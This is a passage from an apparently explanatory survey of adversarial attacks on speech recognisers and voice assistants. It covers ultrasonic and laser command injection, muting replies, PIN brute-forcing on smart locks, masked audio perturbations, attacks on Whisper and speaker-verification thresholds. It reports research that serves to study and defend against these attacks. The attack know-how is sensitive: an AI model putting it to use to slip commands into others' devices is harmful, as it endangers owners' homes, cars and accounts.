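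Linearity also doesn't explain why a network would give weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns are real and useful for the task. They defined a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A fragile feature is useful but not robust. One example could be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. The texture helps tell the two apart, so training only for accuracy encourages a network to use it.

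In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that an ordinary network gave it a different, chosen label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that people would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified unaltered pictures well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats. This explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns.

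They also did the reverse, building a dataset meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on it produced a network that resisted some attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network was only 2.0% accurate under one fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial inputs. They found that fragile features had remained in the dataset.

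Ilyas and colleagues conceded that some adversarial examples don't use fragile features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' outputs. If the outputs barely changed, the example was a bug. On small images, weak attacks often found bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the copies shared.

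The bugs were also brittle. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the examples chosen for not transferring reverted to their original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. An attack that has to work through a camera or across a room would presumably have to rely on shared features, which would also help it transfer. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and uses this to make targeted examples that transfer well.

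Another possible cause, studied more recently, is how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to "cat". Small effects add up as in the linear example, but across features instead of samples.

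Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial networks. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the training data affected how well they transferred between networks. Only 5% transferred when the data had no correlations and each network could arrange its features differently, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced nearly identical arrangements. In image classifiers, the perturbations followed the predicted pattern closely when the final layer had fewer dimensions than classes, but only weakly when it had as many. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

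Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they showed that more superposition makes a network easier to attack and that training against attacks reduces superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition there directly, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism.

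These experiments used images or artificial data, and their findings don't fully match the results for speech. If models trained on similar data share weaknesses, adversarial audio should transfer between speech recognisers better than Zheng and colleagues report. One possible reason is that producing a chosen transcript requires the recogniser to interpret dozens of consecutive frames as the attacker intended, so an attack that transfers to most of them still fails.

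## Commands that microphones pick up and people do not hear

Attackers can use ultrasound or laser light to send an ordinary spoken command to a microphone without people nearby hearing it. This may work even when they can't compute a perturbation that transfers to a commercial recogniser. The recogniser correctly transcribes the signal it receives, so the attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or thousands of queries. The attack exploits a weakness in the hardware, before the signal is digitised.

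### Why a microphone records ultrasound as speech

People can't hear ultrasound, and a phone isn't supposed to record it, because a low-pass filter removes high frequencies before the converter samples the signal. But the sound passes through the microphone and an amplifier before the filter, and neither responds in exact proportion to its input. If s(t) is the incoming sound, the output is roughly A·s(t) + B·s(t)², where B is small.

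The attacker takes the spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, with frequency f. The algebra for the squared term takes three lines:

Sound in the air: s(t) = [1 + m(t)] · cos(2πft)

Squared term: B·s(t)² = (B/2) · [1 + m(t)]² · [1 + cos(4πft)]

After the filter: (B/2) · [1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²]

Everything in the first line is ultrasound. Squaring it produces some signal around twice the carrier's frequency, which the filter removes along with A·s(t). It also produces a part without the carrier, which the filter lets through because it lies in the audible band. This part contains a faint copy of the command, B·m(t), along with some distortion from m(t)² and a constant that makes no sound. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler case, in which steady tones at 38 and 40 kHz leave a 2 kHz tone in the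 recording.

The distortion is tolerable but not negligible. When m(t) is 0.2, the distortion is a tenth as large as the command. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the speech features of the word "Hey" differed from the original after a phone recorded it. The word scored 3.1 when played normally and 7.6 when sent by ultrasound. The paper cites 8 as the score below which recognisers usually still work.

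Squaring also limits the range. If the ultrasound arrives at half the amplitude, the recorded command shrinks to a quarter, whereas ordinary speech would shrink only to half. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech. The attacker can turn up the power, but the loudspeaker's response has a squared term too, so at higher power it starts to play the command aloud.

### DolphinAttack and the problem of range

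In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 16 products running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Their silent commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone and manipulated the navigation system in an Audi. Every product except the iPhone 6 Plus transcribed a complete test command without error.

Commands worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s and 165 cm on an Amazon Echo, but only from 18 cm on an iPhone 7 Plus, 10 cm in the Audi and 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. The age of the phones doesn't explain the differences, since the limit was 7.5 cm for the iPhone 5s and 30 cm for the later iPhone SE. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the microphones, amplifiers and filters in each model. A second iPhone SE gave results similar to the first, so an attacker could practise on one phone and then attack another of the same model.

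These distances were measured in an office with a powerful laboratory loudspeaker. Background noise made longer commands unreliable. In simulated settings, an Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise. The shorter "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time with street noise. With a smartphone as the transmitter, the attack had a range of 2 cm, which an amplifier and ultrasonic transducer extended to 27 cm. That might be enough for an attacker standing close to the victim on a crowded train, but noise on the train could make the attack unreliable.

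*POSTER: Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported a range of 2 to 3 metres against an Android phone and an Echo. To reach further without becoming audible, Roy and colleagues split the signal between loudspeakers. Some played only the steady carrier, which contains no speech to leak. Others played the voice part. Loudspeaker distortion squares part of the signal, which would still produce audible sound from the voice part, so the researchers cut the voice into narrow frequency bands and played each band through its own loudspeakers. This made the leak from each loudspeaker fainter and lower in pitch. The signals combined into the complete command only in the victim's microphone.

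Devices responded to half of the wake words played through an array of 61 small loudspeakers at an average distance of 24 feet (7.3 metres). The greatest distances were 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for Samsung's assistant. Roy and colleagues calculated that the leak stayed 5 to 10 dB below the threshold of hearing, but would have been almost 5 dB above it without the separate bands. They had in mind an attacker in a parked car. The attack worked from outside a house when the windows were open, but closed doors and windows stopped it. More power might get through, but they didn't know whether ultrasound that strong would become audible inside the human ear.

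### Through a table top, or from the victim's own loudspeaker

SurfingAttack sends ultrasound through solid material, such as the table top a phone is lying on. According to Xia, Chen and Xu, in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, the attacker needs a special transducer but no line of sight. Their comparison of attacks gives no range for SurfingAttack. Its first silent command turns down Google Assistant's volume so that the user doesn't hear the replies to the commands that follow.

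NUIT, an attack by Xia and colleagues, needs no ultrasonic equipment because it uses frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, the top of the range that an ordinary loudspeaker can play. The usual modulation puts a copy of the speech on each side of the carrier frequency and takes up about 12 kHz, twice the space available, so NUIT sends only one copy. The squared term in the microphone's response still recovers the command, with slightly more distortion. Because any loudspeaker can play the sound, an attacker in another country can deliver it through an app, a web page or a quiet passage in a video.

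One version of the attack plays the command through the target device's own loudspeaker, and it worked on 10 of 17 devices. Assistants mute or turn down their loudspeaker shortly after hearing the wake word, in some cases after only 0.77 seconds, so the command has to be short enough to fit into that time, as "Open the door" is. The assistant answered aloud on all ten devices except three iPhones (the 8, X and XR), where Siri's replies have their own volume setting. On the others, turning down the replies would also have turned down the attack.

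In the other version, one device attacks a second one nearby. In one test, a web page open on an iMac made an Android phone open a smart lock. This version worked on 16 of the 17 devices, and on 15 of them the attacker could also silence the device's replies. Xia and colleagues report a maximum distance of 4.6 metres, though their standard test placed the devices only 25 cm apart.

Some people might hear NUIT. Xia and colleagues treat sound above 16 kHz as inaudible and keep its level below a hearing curve, but Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. When some of DolphinAttack's signal fell below 20 kHz, it sounded like crickets. A family with children might therefore notice a NUIT attack that an older person living alone would miss.

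### Laser light on the microphone

A laser beam stays narrow over a long distance, so it can reach much further than ultrasound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's brightness in step with a recorded command and aimed the beam at a device's microphone opening. The microphone registered the changes in brightness as sound. Squaring is unnecessary because the brightness follows the command directly.

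To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip beside the membrane produced a strong signal, probably because it creates a current that the circuit processes as if it came from the membrane. Covering the chip with opaque resin removed this signal. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, and the researchers suspected that the light made the membrane vibrate.

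An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised each of four commands three times in a row. A 60-milliwatt laser succeeded against all 17 devices tested from at least 5 metres, and against most of the smart speakers from 50 metres, where the corridor ended. For phones, the maximum range was 5 to 10 metres. A 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for consumer laser pointers in the United States, still worked on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of a longer corridor.

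The attack failed abruptly at the edge of its range. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

In the corridor tests, the microphones faced the laser directly, which made the attack easier than it would be on a smart speaker in its normal position. Sugawara and colleagues ran a more realistic test by standing a Google Home upright on a fourth-floor window sill and aiming at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The command got through closed double glazing on a windy night, using no more power than a laser pointer. A curtain or a thick enough cover over the microphone would presumably have stopped it, though the thin fabric on the Home Mini did not block the laser.

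The owner might also notice a bright spot on the device. Infrared light avoids that risk and worked on a Google Home from 30 cm. The researchers didn't test it at longer distances because invisible beams can damage eyes.

### What has to go right for the attacker

| Attack | Greatest distance reported | Path to the microphone | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | 2 to 175 cm, depending on the device | Clear air | An ultrasonic loudspeaker |
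| Roy and colleagues' array | About 7 to 9 metres | Clear air, or an open window | 61 ultrasonic loudspeakers |
| SurfingAttack | None given by Xia and colleagues | Solid material | A special transducer |
| NUIT | 4.6 metres between devices | Air, without line of sight | A loudspeaker playing the attacker's file |
| Light Commands | 5 to more than 110 metres | Line of sight, including through glass | A laser aimed at the microphone opening |

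Each attack also depends on the assistant's settings. An inaudible "Hey Siri" does nothing if the device isn't listening for its wake word. The iPhone 4s, which had the longest range in the DolphinAttack tests, listened for the phrase only while it was charging. A smart speaker is an easier target in this respect because it stays in one place and listens all day.

Checking the speaker's voice gave limited protection when Sugawara and colleagues ran their tests. Smart speakers left voice recognition off by default, and even with it on, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases to unknown voices but let them unlock doors. iPhones and Android phones checked the voice only for the wake word, so they would accept "Hey Siri" or "OK Google" in the owner's voice and then obey a command in someone else's. Apple's iOS 17 speaker check, which can also cover the whole request, should make this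 harder.

Attackers may not need a recording of the owner either. Sugawara and colleagues enrolled one woman's voice on four phones and tablets, and each device accepted at least one of 18 synthetic voices. Zhang and colleagues had earlier activated Siri with 35 of 89 synthetic voices, but the enrolled "owner" in that test was also a synthetic voice. Both tests are old and provide little evidence of how well a typical owner's profile would resist such an attack, but they suggest that the voice check was too loose to protect a front door.

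Some commands required a PIN. An August smart lock linked to Google Home allowed unlimited guesses, so a program speaking every four-digit code would need at most 36 hours to open it. Google Home answered each wrong guess aloud, so this would work only in an empty house or with the volume turned down. Alexa allowed three wrong guesses before it required the phone app. But assistants often opened garage doors without any PIN, so an attacker could choose an unprotected command instead.

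The attacks worked somewhat less well on cars. Voice commands unlocked a Tesla and started a Ford's engine through accounts linked to an assistant. But the Tesla wouldn't start without its key nearby, and the Ford's engine stopped when the researchers shifted out of Park.

Finally, the owner must not hear the device's reply. An attacker can start with a command to lower the volume, which silences some devices and leaves others barely audible. The lights that many smart speakers show when they hear a command still come on, so someone looking at the device could notice the attack. The attack is more likely to go unnoticed when a phone is in a pocket or a speaker is in an empty room.

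### Makers' responses and newer devices

Before publishing their findings in November 2019, Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, August, Ford, Tesla and Analog Devices, a large supplier of microphones. They stayed in contact with the companies' security teams but report no fix by any of them, though the companies may have made changes later. An opaque barrier over the microphone's sensitive parts would require new hardware, but a software update could perhaps let existing speakers detect an attack by comparing the signals from their microphones, since a narrow beam reaches only one.

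Hardware that resists ultrasonic commands might also make a phone worse at picking up ordinary speech, as the iPhone 6 Plus shows. Zhang and colleagues cited its microphone as one that resists silent commands, and Xia and colleagues later traced the resistance to a weak amplifier. Its output stayed in proportion to the input up to 115 dB, whereas the iPhone X's stopped doing so at 73 dB, a level well within reach of an attack. The same amplifier made the phone bad at picking up its owner's voice. When the researchers played an ordinary command softly from 30 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke up 45% of the time and never recognized the command, while the iPhone X and XR got it right every time, even at 50 cm. Xia and colleagues suspect that Apple moved to stronger amplifiers in later phones for this reason, which would mean that the change that made Siri more useful also made it easier to attack.

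The newest device tested in these experiments was a 2021 MacBook Pro, and none of the assistants had been rebuilt on a language model. Later tests may exist, but these results don't show whether current products still respond to ultrasound or light.

A new language model wouldn't fix the microphone, but it could change how well the attacks work, because recognition software affected the results on the same hardware. Facebook's Portal Mini ran two assistants, and a laser aimed at the same microphone needed six times as much power to get a command through to Facebook's assistant as to Alexa. On an iPhone SE, DolphinAttack reached Siri from 30 cm and Google's voice search in Chrome from 16 cm. An assistant that copes better with distorted speech and loosely worded requests might therefore respond to attacks from further away. The extra range would be of little use to a burglar if the assistant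 also asked for confirmation on the owner's phone before unlocking the door.

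## Altered sound that changes what speech recognition hears

An attacker can also hide a command in audible sound. People may hear it as noise, a song or a different sentence, while the recogniser transcribes the words the attacker chose.

### Commands that sound like noise

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) refined the garbled commands of 2015 and 2016. They worked out which details of the audio a recogniser discards and changed only those.

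The most useful of these details is phase. Software splits each short frame of sound into frequencies and describes each one by two numbers, a and b. These determine the frequency's strength, √(a² + b²), and its phase, the point in its cycle at which the frame begins. Most recognisers keep only the strength. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a strength of 5, so replacing one with the other alters the sound wave without changing what the recogniser keeps. Playing a very short stretch of sound backwards also preserves the strength of every frequency in it. But the reversed stretches no longer join smoothly, and people hear the jumps as noise.

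The researchers also tried adding high tones, which preprocessing filters out, and speeding up the speech. None of these changes requires knowledge of the model. Ten recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, transcribed a garbled version of every phrase tested, such as "open the door". For the commercial services, the researchers needed fewer than ten queries to find a version that worked. They report that the white-box method Carlini and colleagues used against Sphinx could take 32 hours.

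After testing those clips as audio files, Abdullah and colleagues played the most distorted ones through a loudspeaker about 30 cm from a microphone. They tried four commands on each of six speech recognisers, and 20 of the 24 attempts succeeded. One recogniser, a version of the open-source Kaldi, at first recognised none of its clips and needed less distorted ones. The researchers suspected that its training data contained too little noisy speech.

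Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test, so it is uncertain whether people can understand these clips. They argued that a small test would be anecdotal, and that the online test by Carlini and colleagues left too many factors uncontrolled, including the listeners' age, first language and equipment. Instead, they relied on published research about hearing and picked the worst-sounding clips by ear. The objections to online tests are fair, but people who already know the command are poor judges of whether a stranger could understand it, as the garbled "call 911" showed.

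### Aiming at the transcript

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings that people can understand so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as entirely different sentences. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech and had full access to its parameters.

It is harder for an attacker to force a chosen sentence than a chosen image label, because the same sentence can be spoken quickly or slowly. DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank" in each of 50 frames per second. It then produces a transcript by merging repeated letters and deleting the blanks, so many frame sequences spell the same words. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers use to train such recognisers, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that spell a given transcript.

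Suppose there are only two frames and the attacker wants the transcript "a". The first frame gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Three sequences produce the right transcript:

- "a" then "a": 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- "a" then blank: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- blank then "a": 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The total is 0.72, and the loss is −ln(0.72), or about 0.33. If a perturbation raises the probability of "a" in the second frame to 0.5, the total rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. The attacker can therefore use small changes in the loss to guide the perturbation long before the transcript changes, and doesn't have to decide in advance which frame should contain which letter.

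Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings and made DeepSpeech produce the chosen transcript for all 1,000 pairs. The perturbation's peak amplitude was on average 31 dB below the original recording's, or about one thirty-fifth as large. This figure compares peaks rather than power, so it isn't a signal-to-noise ratio. Making DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences took a louder perturbation, at −20 dB. Making it transcribe nothing was easiest and took a perturbation quieter than −45 dB.

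A second version of the loss no longer penalised letters that were already right. If the recogniser outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter needs to change. This lowered the average to −38 dB, but the transcripts were reliable only with a simple decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares several candidate transcripts often produced one close but not identical to the target.

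A single gradient step works well on images but could not make a speech recogniser produce a chosen transcript. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner concluded that speech recognisers are much less linear than image classifiers, so the linearity explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for images probably covers only part of what happens with speech.

The attack was also fragile. Playing the file through the air destroyed the attacker's transcript, and so did adding random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of normal speech. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive such noise and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression.

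### Hiding the perturbation under the original sound

Listeners can hear Carlini and Wagner's faint perturbation because it stays at a fairly steady level through loud and quiet passages. An attacker can hide a perturbation better by using masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. Software can estimate from the original recording how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before people notice it, and the attacker tries to keep the perturbation below that threshold.

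Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the threshold of human hearing to hide changes in audio files given to the speech recognizer Kaldi. Allowing no changes above the threshold made the attack much harder. Under that limit, and with limited computation, transcripts of altered speech had a word error rate of more than 100% relative to the attacker's sentence. (The rate counts wrong, missing and added words against the length of the attacker's sentence, so extra words can push it above 100%.) With up to ten times as much computation, 91% to 98% of attempts produced exactly the attacker's sentence, depending on the setting and on whether the original was speech or music.

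Successful examples had an average SNR of 21.8 dB when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB, and 19.4 dB when it could not exceed it at all. The stricter setting therefore used more power, but less of it was audible by the researchers' own measure, so SNR would rank the two settings in the wrong order for audibility.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, a newer recogniser built entirely from neural networks. They first found a small perturbation that worked and then reshaped it by minimising

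L(f(x + δ), y) + α · (average excess over the masking threshold)

A part of the perturbation 2 dB below the threshold adds nothing to the second term, and a part 5 dB above it adds 5. The program raises α while the attack works and lowers it when the attack fails. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered files exactly as the attacker intended, but only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

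Both groups tested listeners, and the results depended heavily on what the listeners were asked. Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people transcribe clips over headphones in a soundproof room. Their word error rate was 12.6% for both original and altered clips, and nobody detected the hidden sentence. In a second test, listeners who could compare the versions directly usually rated the original as better. The main exception was a recording of birdsong, for which many gave the altered versions almost the same score.

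Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online. When listeners heard a single clip and were asked about background noise, they reported some in 19% of the originals, 23% of the masked clips and 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When listeners heard both versions, however, they picked out the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The single-clip test is closer to a real attack, because a victim normally hears one version once. The side-by-side test matters more for a well-known song, which people can compare with their memory of it.

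Inaudible perturbations are vulnerable to audio compression, which is designed to remove what people can't hear. When Schönherr and colleagues passed their altered files through MP3 encoding, the hidden sentence came out distorted. The original sentence did not come back either, and they had not trained Kaldi on MP3 files, so the test doesn't establish that compression is a usable defence. They expected that training on compressed audio would only force attackers to use louder, audible perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's result fits that expectation, since their perturbations needed an extra 15 dB to survive MP3 compression, which would be a serious drawback for an attacker who depends on secrecy.

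### From a file to a room

None of Qin and colleagues' masked clips worked in simulated rooms. The researchers then used expectation over transformation, optimising the perturbation over many simulated echoes, and tested it in 100 simulated rooms not used in the optimisation. Between 63% and 65% of attempts succeeded, but every listener asked about noise heard it. Adding masking to these clips reduced success to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of them.

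That 83% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 23%. Listeners in the second study reported noise in only 6% of the original clips, a third of the earlier share, perhaps because they also heard some very noisy ones. If anything, the comparison therefore understates the loss of stealth. Qin and colleagues say they did not get the attack to work in a real room.

Yakura and Sakuma had done that in 2018 with a similar method, against DeepSpeech. According to Qin and colleagues, their attack worked with phrases of two or three words but not with full sentences, and in one case the perturbation was louder than the original audio.

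| Attack | Recogniser | Strength of the perturbation | Success as a file | Success through air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues, 2019 | Ten, five of them commercial | The command itself is garbled | Every phrase, after a few tries | 20 of 24 commands on six recognisers, at 30 cm |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | DeepSpeech | −31 dB, comparing peaks | 100% | None |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2018 | Kaldi | SNR of about 18 to 22 dB | 91% to 98% | Not tested |
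| Qin and colleagues, 2019, masking only | Lingvo | Fitted to the masking threshold | 100% | None, in simulated rooms |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019, masking and echo | Lingvo | Noise heard in 83% of clips | Designed for rooms | About 50%, in simulated rooms |

Only one attack in the table worked in a real room, and its audio was not designed to sound normal. The others either were delivered only as audio files or lost most of their stealth.

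### Songs, telephone calls and altered speech

Attackers of commercial recognisers lack access to the model's parameters, and most of their attacks make changes that people can hear. In 2018, Yuan and colleagues introduced CommanderSong, which hides a command in a song so that listeners will take the perturbation for part of the music or a poor recording. They computed the perturbation on Kaldi and reported that the attack worked when played through the air. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 15.3 dB, meaning the perturbation had about 3% of the song's power. Schönherr and colleagues called the over-the-air version very limited because the attacker had to adjust it to each loudspeaker and recording device.

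Devil's Whisper extended the idea to four commercial systems. According to Aravindhan and colleagues, it combines a local model with an openly available one and relies on the result transferring to the target. Presumably, each surrogate is meant to make up for the other's weaknesses.

An attacker who alters a song has to wait until somebody plays it near a listening device. TAINT instead sends the altered sound over a phone call or online meeting, so the attacker can choose the victim and the moment. The victim's phone still has to play the sound aloud near the target device. The connection also adds distortion, and lost or delayed data can ruin the command. Only two of the attacks on recognisers listed in the 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues work over a phone connection. One is TAINT, which can produce a transcript the attacker chooses and had succeeded against four models. The other,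 Kenansville, removes some of the frequencies in speech and only causes errors.

SMACK changes the prosody of a spoken sentence (its rhythm, stress and melody) until the recogniser transcribes it as different words. It adds no noise, so a listener would hear a clear voice speaking slightly oddly. Wang and colleagues list it as a targeted attack on five models, with the audio either supplied as a file or played through the air, and rate it as less susceptible to noise than CommanderSong or Devil's Whisper.

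SNR can't measure this kind of change. If a speaker stretches the first word a little, everything after it shifts, so subtracting one recording from the other leaves a large difference even though the two sound nearly alike. For two equally loud recordings that no longer line up at all, the SNR would be about −3 dB, the same as if noise twice as powerful as the speech had been added. Listening tests are the only reasonable way to check whether SMACK is stealthy, and listeners would need to judge whether the voice sounds natural as well as clean.

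These are the inventors' claims, all published by 2023. Wang and colleagues found that newer assistants resisted over-the-air attacks better than such claims suggest.

### Whisper and other current recognisers

OpenAI trained Whisper on roughly 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, and it transcribes accented and noisy speech well. Researchers have since attacked it in several ways, mostly to cause transcription errors rather than to make it output a sentence they chose.

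Whisper writes its transcript one piece of text at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. In 2024, Raina and colleagues made a single short sound that, when added to the start of almost any recording, leads Whisper to produce this marker immediately and return an empty transcript. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studied attacks that suppress only part of the transcript, which could be harder to notice. It also found that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence.

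Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report figures for this and other attacks in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. They computed every attack on Whisper-small and measured word error rates with and without a filter. They also tested the same sounds on a copy of the model that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed recordings with the correct transcripts.

| Attack on Whisper-small | No defence | Low-pass filter | Adversarial training |
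|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 16.3% | 8.7% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Liao and colleagues' attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 71.3% |

The muting sound is the most effective attack on the undefended model, but it is almost useless once a filter is applied. This supports the finding in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, though neither result concerns perturbations hidden by masking. The attackers had not designed their sounds to survive the defences, so the low figures are weak evidence of how an adaptive attack would perform.

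Liao and colleagues' own attack gets past the defences by altering a numerical description of the speech instead of adding noise to the recording. An encoder turns the speech into numbers describing its sounds, the attack changes them slightly, and a vocoder, a program that generates speech from such numbers, turns them back into audio. The attack also worked well on recognisers that were not used to compute the changes, where it beat the strongest conventional attack by an average of 26.6 percentage points. Among these, Whisper-large got 53% of words wrong, and two recognisers of a different design got about 40% wrong.

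Earlier attacks on speech recognisers transferred less well, but causing errors is much easier than producing a chosen command on a model the attacker has never seen. The recogniser's mistakes are also less surprising if the vocoder makes a sentence hard for people to follow.

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on live speech, where the attacker has to produce a perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. Their program transcribes what the speaker has said so far, uses a language model to predict what comes next, and computes three seconds of sound to fit the prediction. Against Wav2Vec 2.0, the attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, about three times the effect of the best earlier attack on live speech. The predictions contributed up to 20 percentage points to the error rate.

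With no delay between listening and attacking, the program even outperformed projected gradient descent applied to the complete recording. A real attacker could not avoid a delay, because the program takes 0.6 seconds on average to compute each perturbation. The attack could spoil live captions or meeting minutes, but it would not make an assistant unlock a door. Xie and colleagues tested it on recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud, where the next words are probably easier to hear and predict than in a noisy conversation.

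### More training data and the two kinds of error

Large training sets have clearly made recognisers better at coping with accidental noise. There was less to gain on clean read speech, where Lingvo's word error rate was already 4.5% in 2019. The evidence is mixed on whether large training sets help against deliberate perturbations, and the results depend on how hard the attacker tries.

Weak attacks seem to work less well on larger models. In 2025, Aravindhan and colleagues applied the same single-step attack to two versions of Whisper. At an SNR of 19 dB, the word error rate rose from 5.6% to 26.7% for the tiny version, but only from 2.1% to 6.4% for distil-large-v3, a compressed form of the large version. The two models differ in both size and training method, so the difference in robustness can't be attributed to more data alone. The attack also altered the features directly, and altering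 the sound may give different results.

A stronger attack with full access removes most of this advantage. Despite its large training set, Whisper-small went from under 5% to 61% under projected gradient descent and to almost 100% with the muting sound. Liao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which robustness to natural noise did not carry over to adversarial examples. This is expected, since even hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary recordings would contain hardly any worst-case noise.

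The bigger gap in the evidence concerns attacks that make a recogniser output a transcript the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, but against a recogniser that is now long out of date. For distil-large-v3, Aravindhan and colleagues offer only hand-picked examples. An attacker with full access to a current recogniser could probably control its transcript, but it is much less clear how faint the perturbation could be and whether it would still work when played aloud in a room.

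Better training may even help an attacker whose commands sound like noise. The version of Kaldi that rejected Abdullah and colleagues' most distorted clips probably did so because it was bad at noisy speech in general. A recogniser that has learned to understand speech over loud background noise has also learned to pick words out of sound in which a bystander might hear none. Whisper computes its features from the strength of each frequency and ignores phase, so reversing short stretches of sound should in principle still work on it. Wav2Vec takes in the raw sound wave and might be harder to fool this way.

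## Passing as someone else's voice or face

Developers train speech recognisers to ignore who is speaking, and speaker-verification models to ignore most of what the person says. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, point out that an attack designed for one may therefore fail against the other. An attacker who gets a recogniser to accept a hidden command may still have to pass as the device's owner, while an attacker who phones a bank may only need to pass as the customer.

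### Similarity scores and thresholds

The list of numbers that an identity check computes from a recording or photograph is a vector, typically with hundreds of entries. Training brings the vectors of the same person close together and moves those of different people apart. A common measure of how close a new vector a comes to the enrolled vector b is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

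score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Suppose the vectors have only three numbers and the enrolled one is (1, 2, 2). The owner's next attempt gives (2, 1, 2) and scores 8/9, or 0.89. A stranger's attempt gives (2, 2, −1) and scores 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts the owner and rejects the stranger.

Real scores overlap. The table shows the trade-off for a bank that gets 10,000 calls a day, 100 of them from impostors, using invented but plausible error rates.

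| Threshold | Owners refused | Impostors accepted | Owners refused per day | Impostors accepted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 12% | 99 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 4% | 4% | 396 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 12% | 1% | 1,188 | 1 |

The two percentages are equal at 4%, which researchers call the equal error rate. It is convenient for comparing systems, but a bank is unlikely to use it to choose a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 keeps out three more impostors a day but turns away almost 800 more customers.

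The impostors in this table are strangers speaking in their own voices. An attacker can succeed more often by playing a recording or clone of the victim, adding a perturbation to another voice or face, planting a trigger when the victim enrols, or feeding the software false video in place of the camera's picture.

### Cloned voices and the detectors meant to catch them

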